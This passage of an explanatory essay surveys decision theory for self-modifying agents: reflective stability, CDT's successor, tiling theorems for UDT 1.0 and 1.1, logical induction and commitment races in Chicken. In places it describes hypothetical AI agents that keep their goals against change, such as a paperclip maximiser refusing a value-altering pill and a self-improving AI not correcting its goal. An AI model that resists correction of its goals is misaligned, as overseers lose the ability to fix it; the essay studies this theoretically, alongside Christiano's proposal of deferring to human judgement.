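Schwarz thinks that neither problem is more far-fetched than the other, so we cannot say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world. A reader of his post objects that people constantly judge one another's characters and reward those they find trustworthy, whereas nobody punishes people for being the kind who would take one box. That seems right about everyday life, and it favours being someone who keeps assurances. But Schwarz replies that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and the interests of others. These concerns give the later self its own reason to keep its word, so the success of trustworthy people does not show that a later self without such a reason should follow a policy.

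## Whether an agent would keep its own decision rule

A policy does little good for an agent that will later see no reason to follow it. An agent that can rewrite its decision rule, or build a successor with a different one, can solve this problem by making itself or its successor follow the policy. This raises the question of whether an agent that follows a given decision theory would choose to keep following it. The agent would gain nothing by changing its rule under the five conditions of the decomposition proof, but it may gain a great deal if someone can predict what it will do.

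### Approving of a successor

An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it would approve of a successor that resembles it in that respect. Reflective stability also requires that it approve of no other kind of successor. In *Reflective stability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough.

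Suppose a satisficer accepts any option worth more than 5. It expects 6 from building another satisficer and 9 from building an agent that maximises expected utility. It is reflectively consistent because it would approve of building the satisficer, but its satisficing is not reflectively stable because it would also approve of building the maximiser. By contrast, an agent that wants only to make paperclips has a reflectively stable goal, because it will normally expect fewer paperclips from a successor that wants something else.

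In the discussion of Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Wei Dai points out that an agent may keep all its plans and still want a different decision rule. A sophisticated agent never abandons a plan, because it adopts only plans that it will carry out. Suppose it hears about Nesov's coin game before the toss. It foresees that it would refuse to pay after heads, so it expects to get nothing. If it could, it would turn itself into an agent that pays, which is worth 45 to it. Another commenter mentions a similar idea from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who calls a decision theory self-recommending if it permits an agent to choose that same theory.

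A stable feature need not be a good one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can see that people would die if he took it. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it care about people, for the same kind of reason. We can expect a self-improving AI to correct a misunderstanding of general relativity as it gets better at understanding the world, but we cannot expect it to correct its goal, because by its own standards the goal is not a mistake.

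Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of prior probabilities and of some decision theories. A Bayesian agent wants its successors to have its own prior, or that prior updated on its evidence, so a badly chosen prior may survive any amount of self-improvement. In a comment on the article, Paul Christiano agrees that such flaws do not correct themselves, but he doubts that designers must get every setting right in advance. They could instead build a system that defers to human judgement. Such a system might replace its first prior and decision theory with the ones people would endorse after reflection. Christiano finds this approach more promising because deferring to people about values would need much the same techniques.

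### What a causal decision theorist would build

Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined Mary, changing her decision rule can still affect what he puts in box A. With Arntzenius's payoffs and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, becoming someone who takes only box A is worth $9 to her, while remaining someone who takes both boxes is worth $2. Under CDT, she should therefore pay up to $7 to stop following CDT, so the theory is not even reflectively consistent in this case.

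If the predictor has already examined her, no change can affect the box, so she wants a successor that takes both.

Suppose Mary can rewrite herself at noon and will face two Newcomb problems in the evening. One predictor examined her in the morning, and another will examine her in the afternoon. The table gives the causal value she assigns to each design at noon, where p is her credence that the morning predictor put $10 in his box A.

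| Design | Morning predictor | Afternoon predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep CDT | 10p + 1 | 2 | 10p + 3 |
| Take both boxes in the first problem, only A in the second | 10p + 1 | 9 | 10p + 10 |
| Take only box A in both (UDT) | 10p | 9 | 10p + 9 |

She would pay up to $6 to become a UDT agent, but up to $7 to become the agent in the middle row. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes this successor. The successor takes into account everything correlated with its choice, as long as the correlation arose through its creation at noon or after that. Any agents it builds will also use noon as the cutoff.

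This rule is odd because the morning predictor may be just as accurate as the afternoon one. He may even have foreseen that Mary would rewrite herself and worked out what her successor would do. The successor will still take both of his boxes and will usually find box A empty. It has no reason to adopt UDT, because by its own standards it cannot influence the morning's predictions. CDT's successor and UDT are therefore different decision theories that are each stable under self-modification, and Yudkowsky uses them as an example of a choice that self-improvement will not settle.

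Some decision theorists take this as evidence against CDT. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) hold in *Understanding Trust* that a decision theory is in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another. Schwarz gives the usual causalist reply that Mary has no chance to switch in Newcomb's problem, because she chooses long after the predictor has acted.

Instability counts against a decision theory only if the rewards depend on what agents do and not on how they decide. Any agent that values money has reason to replace its decision theory if someone pays it enough. A UDT agent that expects to lose $9 by becoming a CDT agent should accept $1,000 to do so. If someone rewarded only agents that chose the first option in alphabetical order, agents following almost any other theory would have reason to adopt that rule. Defenders of one-boxing think the rewards in Newcomb's problem do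 depend only on what agents do, since anyone who will take only box A gets the money. Schwarz can reply that the money depends on a disposition Mary had earlier, not on what she does with the boxes in front of her.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defends a version of functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, and treats the dispute as one about what we are calling rational. It gives the example of an extortionist who encrypts a company's data and asks for $100 to restore it. He attacks only companies that he predicts will pay, so he rarely attacks one that never would. When he does misjudge such a company, it loses its data to save $100. Refusing is then a bad choice in that situation but part of a good policy. The post compares this loss to the loss from honouring any commitment that has stopped being useful, and argues that the word "rational" does not settle whether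 we should judge the choice or the policy. A company that could choose its own rule before the extortionist made his prediction would still have a clear reason to choose refusal.

### Two versions of UDT

A UDT agent seems to have no need to rewrite itself, because it already does what it would have committed to do. Demski and colleagues set out to prove this and knew of no earlier published proof. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them, so they repeat over time like tiles on a floor. They also call this trust, meaning that an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify what that self will do. They hope the idea will eventually help people judge when they can trust an AI's decisions, and when an AI would be content to let people modify it.

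Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that must prove that an action meets some standard before they take it. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for these agents because it implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. An agent that reasons within such a system therefore struggles to show that a successor relying on the same proofs will act well. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle does not arise for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that such agents would preserve themselves.

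Dai's theory has two versions. Let P be the agent's prior and u its utility. UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time. On observing o, the agent performs the act a that maximises

E<sub>P</sub>(u | I do a on observing o).

UDT 1.1 chooses all the responses together, by selecting the policy π that maximises

E<sub>P</sub>(u | my policy is π).

Both formulas rank choices by what the agent would expect on condition of making them, as EDT does.

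A choice between two buttons shows how the versions differ. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of which one it pressed, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if the presses differ. The agent knows these rules throughout.

UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and selects green both times. UDT 1.0 considers each press separately. Suppose the agent gives credence q to pressing red in the other round, regardless of what it presses in this one. Pressing red is then worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. An agent that expects to press red can therefore do so in both rounds, as it predicted, and end up with $5. If the agent didn't know which round it was in, both presses would be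 responses to the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

An agent stuck on red would rewrite itself if it could, because pressing green in the first round and forcing itself to press green in the second would earn it $10 instead of $5. UDT 1.0 is therefore not reflectively consistent in every problem. Dai proposed UDT 1.1 in 2010 to fix this coordination failure.

### The proof for UDT 1.1

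Demski and colleagues treat self-modification as an act that forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. They assume that every such act has an imitation that looks the same from outside but modifies nothing. For example, if a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron, it can also pretend to do so. To get an agent's effective policy, we replace each self-modification in its original policy with the imitation and write the forced responses directly into the policy. The effective policy produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

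The proof needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which requires that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A world that punishes agents for walking east can satisfy this condition, since an agent can walk in another direction, but a world that punishes agents for being written in C++ instead of Python does not, because it punishes them for how they produce their behaviour.

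The theorem states that under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Let M be any self-modifying policy and N its effective policy. N contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. M and N therefore have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. So for every self-modifying policy, the agent has an equally good policy that keeps its decision rule unchanged.

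Suppose an agent hears about Nesov's game before the toss and considers rewriting itself to pay after heads. If the predictor responds only to whether the agent would pay, this plan is worth 45, the same as paying after heads without a rewrite. A UDT agent will pay without rewriting itself. A CDT agent needs the rewrite because it would not pay otherwise.

The theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to change its rule. The agent may be indifferent between its rule and another that produces the same effective policy, and the proof doesn't rule out a switch. In the terms used above, the result is closer to reflective consistency than to reflective stability.

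Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with this theorem about UDT 1.1 either. UDT 1.1 selects every response in a single calculation, so the agent never has to rely on a later decision that it cannot foresee. No powerful agent could work this way in practice, because it would have to decide in advance how to respond to everything it might ever observe. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed that a good theorem of this kind should obey the Vingean Principle, which says that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do.

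### Trusting choices one cannot predict

UDT 1.0 fits that principle better, since the agent makes each decision while still uncertain about the others. But any theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude problems like the two buttons. The simplest way is to add a second assumption, Policy Coordination, which says that whenever some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must judge each response in that policy to be at least as good as its own response to the same observation. The two-button problem violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, yet an agent that expects to press red in the other round judges green to be worse.

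A UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying act if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination both hold. Policy Fairness implies that the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. Policy Coordination then implies that each response in the effective policy is at least as good as what the agent actually does, and none of those responses is self-modifying. Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination bold and unjustifiable. The condition makes the agent trust its later choices by assuming that they are good, without explaining why the agent should believe this.

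Their third theorem reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions that make the agent reason about its own decision procedure.

- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying act fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying act is worth as much as its harmless imitation would be if the agent were already going to give the forced response.
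- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent considers pairs of responses, one to its present observation and one to another. It expects to do at least as well by leaving the other response to a calculation of the best pair as it would by naming the best pair now.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that its best response to the other observation, judged alone, is also part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which acts this will lead to.

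Suppose the agent is considering a modification that would force it to give some response later. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the modification is worth the same as a harmless imitation of it together with that response, which is worth no more than the best available pair of present act and later response. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent expects to do at least as well as that pair by choosing only its present act and leaving the later response to a calculation of the best pair. By Action Coordination, UDT 1.0 would give the same later response as that calculation, and the agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0. Its best ordinary act is therefore at least as good as the modification.

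This theorem satisfies the Vingean Principle in form, because the agent doesn't have to know what it will do later. But Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and list several weaknesses, including severe limits on self-modification. They expect later work to relax these limits considerably, but think some will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a point where it has seen all the consequences.

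Their proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. A known framework allows this without contradiction, but no computer could carry it out. An even stronger assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean Principle.

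The theorems also evaluate every modification by one prior and one utility function. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai points out that values which refer to the agent itself, such as wanting money for "me", are not reflectively consistent. Someone who is about to be copied, and who cares equally about the two people who will result, would want each to give up $1 so that the other can have $10. After the copying, each cares only about herself and refuses. UDT avoids this difficulty by assuming that agents have no such values. Dai is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track.

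Self-modification may also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers learners that choose the hypothesis with the fewest errors on their training data. If their set of hypotheses is limited enough (technically, if it has finite VC dimension), enough data will reliably lead them to a hypothesis close to the best in the set. A learner that changes only its training procedure can keep this guarantee, but it can't gain it for a set that is too rich. A learner that expands the set may lose the guarantee. Testing each change on fresh data does not remove this risk unless the whole family of hypotheses the learner could reach stays limited.

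*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) concludes that an agent whose changes to itself increase its capacity without limit may become unable to generalise from a finite number of corrections. An agent could therefore use expected utility to approve every change and still end up less able to discover that it had been wrong. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern whether the agent wants to change, not whether its judgement about the change is accurate.

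### A mugging with a biased coin

A UDT agent always evaluates policies by its prior, which raises the worry that it may ignore good evidence when the prior is poor. Demski and colleagues answer this worry with a variation on Nesov's game in which the predictor's coin has an unknown bias, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent sees several demonstration tosses before the one that counts. The payments are the same as before, but the predictor could decide in either of two ways whether to give the agent $100 after tails.

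In version A, he asks what the agent would have done after heads, given the demonstration tosses it actually saw. Let h be the probability of heads in the final toss given those demonstrations. A policy of paying after this evidence is worth

−10h + 100(1 − h) = 100 − 110h,

which is positive only if h is below 10/11. The agent should pay if h is lower than this and refuse if it is higher.

In version B, the predictor ignores which demonstrations the agent saw. He gives it the $100 with a probability equal to its overall probability of paying, taken over all the demonstrations it might have seen. Paying after one particular set of demonstrations then raises the chance of a prize after all the others too. Since the final toss has an overall chance of 1/2 of landing tails, the value of paying after this evidence, in proportion to the probability of seeing it, is

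−10h + 0.5 × 100 = 50 − 10h.

This is at least 40 whatever h is, so the agent should always pay.

| Heads in ten demonstration tosses | Chance that the final toss lands heads | Value of paying in version A | Value of paying in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 90.8 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 9 | 10/12 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| 10 | 11/12 | −0.8 | 40.8 |

In version A, the agent uses the demonstrations just as a conditioning agent would if it had to commit before the final toss. It refuses to pay after ten heads in a row. In version B, it pays as if it had seen no demonstrations. The agent behaves differently because the predictor's decision responds to the evidence in only one version.

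In ordinary decisions, a UDT agent chooses as a conditioning agent would, so a poor prior harms both equally. It can do the UDT agent more harm when a predictor links the agent's choices across different possible observations.

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a case where this seems hard to accept. A week after the agent has paid in Nesov's game, the predictor returns, says he is using the same coin toss, and asks for another $10. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal probability, so paying again is worth another 45. If he returns every week for a year, paying each time is worth 2,340 by the prior, and the agent hands over $520 on a toss it has known all along landed heads. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* uses UDT to argue that consistency, as a standard of rationality, can conflict with learning in extreme cases.

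Open-minded updatelessness is an attempt to soften this. The agent still plans from a prior, but may revise that prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. A commenter on Soto's post defends the approach, arguing that it can itself recommend abandoning a policy if the agent knows of a specific, likely enough reason why keeping to it could do harm. If the agent knows of no such reason, the commenter thinks it would be arbitrary to expect harm. The approach helps an agent that overlooked a possibility, but not the agent in the weekly game, which understood the rules and has only learned that the coin landed heads.

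### Beliefs that come from too little thought

The prior in the biased-coin game was sensible, but Demski and colleagues think that an agent with limited computing power has no prior good enough to base a commitment on. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, which knows every logical consequence of its beliefs at once, a real agent has to work them out. It can therefore be uncertain about questions that no observation would settle, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even.

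They start from logical induction, a model of such uncertainty that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed in 2016. Dutch book arguments normally assume that the bookmaker knows no more than the agent. This assumption is hard to state for mathematical claims, because the agent and the bookmaker may both be able to derive the same facts, but with different amounts of work. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent's beliefs not be easy to exploit. The beliefs improve as the agent thinks, but the early ones can be almost anything, so a policy chosen from them would be basically arbitrary.

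Thinking for longer before committing creates a different problem. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $10 if the digit is even and, if the digit is odd, rewards agents that would have paid. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit values a policy of paying at $45. Once it has calculated that the digit is even, it sees only a loss of $10. However long the agent thinks before committing, it will either have poor beliefs or already know things that make some valuable policies look pointless.

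The definition of a policy also becomes unclear. A policy prescribes an act for every observation, but an agent that has thought longer has different beliefs even if it has observed nothing new. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. At any time, however, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing all of those probabilities is longer than any sentence in that set. The agent thus lacks meaningful beliefs about what it might come to believe, and UDT needs such beliefs to compare policies. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed adding beliefs about these long sentences so that each change of mind becomes a Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and some further conditions would allow a theorem for more realistic agents, but they have not proved one.

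Policy Fairness may also fail when the predictor uses a mathematical fact. He has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been odd, although the digit is necessarily even. *Doubts about Updatelessness* supposes he does this by altering the parts of the agent's reasoning that calculate the digit. This works if he can find those parts, but another agent might calculate the same digit in a way he cannot detect. The two agents could then behave identically but receive different rewards, because the predictor's method depends on how they think. In that case, the tiling theorems would not apply.

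### Committing before one knows enough

Soto worked with Demski on a version of UDT for logical inductors. Demski and colleagues report that the version was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. Soto concluded that the difficulty is more than technical. An agent has to decide how far its later acts should depend on what it learns. More dependence lets it respond well to its circumstances, but others may exploit it if they can foresee its responses. The right degree of dependence varies with the agent's prior, so no single rule works for every agent.

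The game of Chicken shows how this can go wrong. Each of two players chooses to be aggressive or to yield. Suppose an aggressive player gets 3 and the player who yields to it gets 1, while two aggressive players get −10 each. An agent that waits to see what the other does can always avoid the −10. But if the other player knows this, it can commit to aggression and leave the waiting agent with 1.

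Suppose two agents that wait get 2 each, and let x be an agent's credence that its opponent has already committed to aggression. Committing is worth 3(1 − x) − 10x = 3 − 13x, and waiting is worth 2(1 − x) + x = 2 − x, so the agent should commit if x is below 1/12. If two agents each put x at 0.05, both will commit and get −10. Either could have avoided this by first learning more about the other, but each expected, given its prior, to do better if its choice didn't depend on what it learned. Thinking carefully about the opponent carries the same risk as watching it, so an agent may have a reason to commit while it still understands very little.

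In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objects to the suggestion that updateless agents fear information. Such an agent responds to news as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant to keep to its policy. He thinks a rational agent could suffer from learning only if another agent deliberately punished it for learning and made itself worse off by doing so.

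Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes and can make its acts depend on what it learns whenever its prior favours this. He argues that the agent must use its prior to decide whether its acts should depend on the information before it has that information, and may decide badly. Yudkowsky's reply removes the fear of information but doesn't solve this problem. In the Chicken example, the agents would still collide even if both could read everything about each other after committing.

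Soto doubts that very intelligent agents will find some way to coordinate, because the task becomes harder as the agents improve. A Go program that gets stronger will find it easier to beat a person but no easier to beat a copy of itself. More capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to gain an advantage over one another. Soto argues that nobody has given a convincing argument that the agents' priors would lead them to compatible policies, but does not claim that they will fail to coordinate.

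Another commenter suggests that agents should update on the results of their calculations but not on their observations. Such an agent would pay in Nesov's game but refuse when the predictor uses a digit of pi that the agent has already calculated. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would be less likely to rush into a commitment. Soto replies that philosophers have found no sharp boundary between what we learn by reasoning and by observation. Even if agents agreed on a boundary, some might gain by committing before calculating, and an agent that always calculated first would be vulnerable to them.

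The commenter accepts that the compromise gives up some value, but thinks games based on mathematical facts are probably rare. An agent that expected one could also make a special commitment beforehand, for example by building another agent to play in its place. It would then be choosing a successor with a different decision rule, so this compromise is not reflectively stable either.
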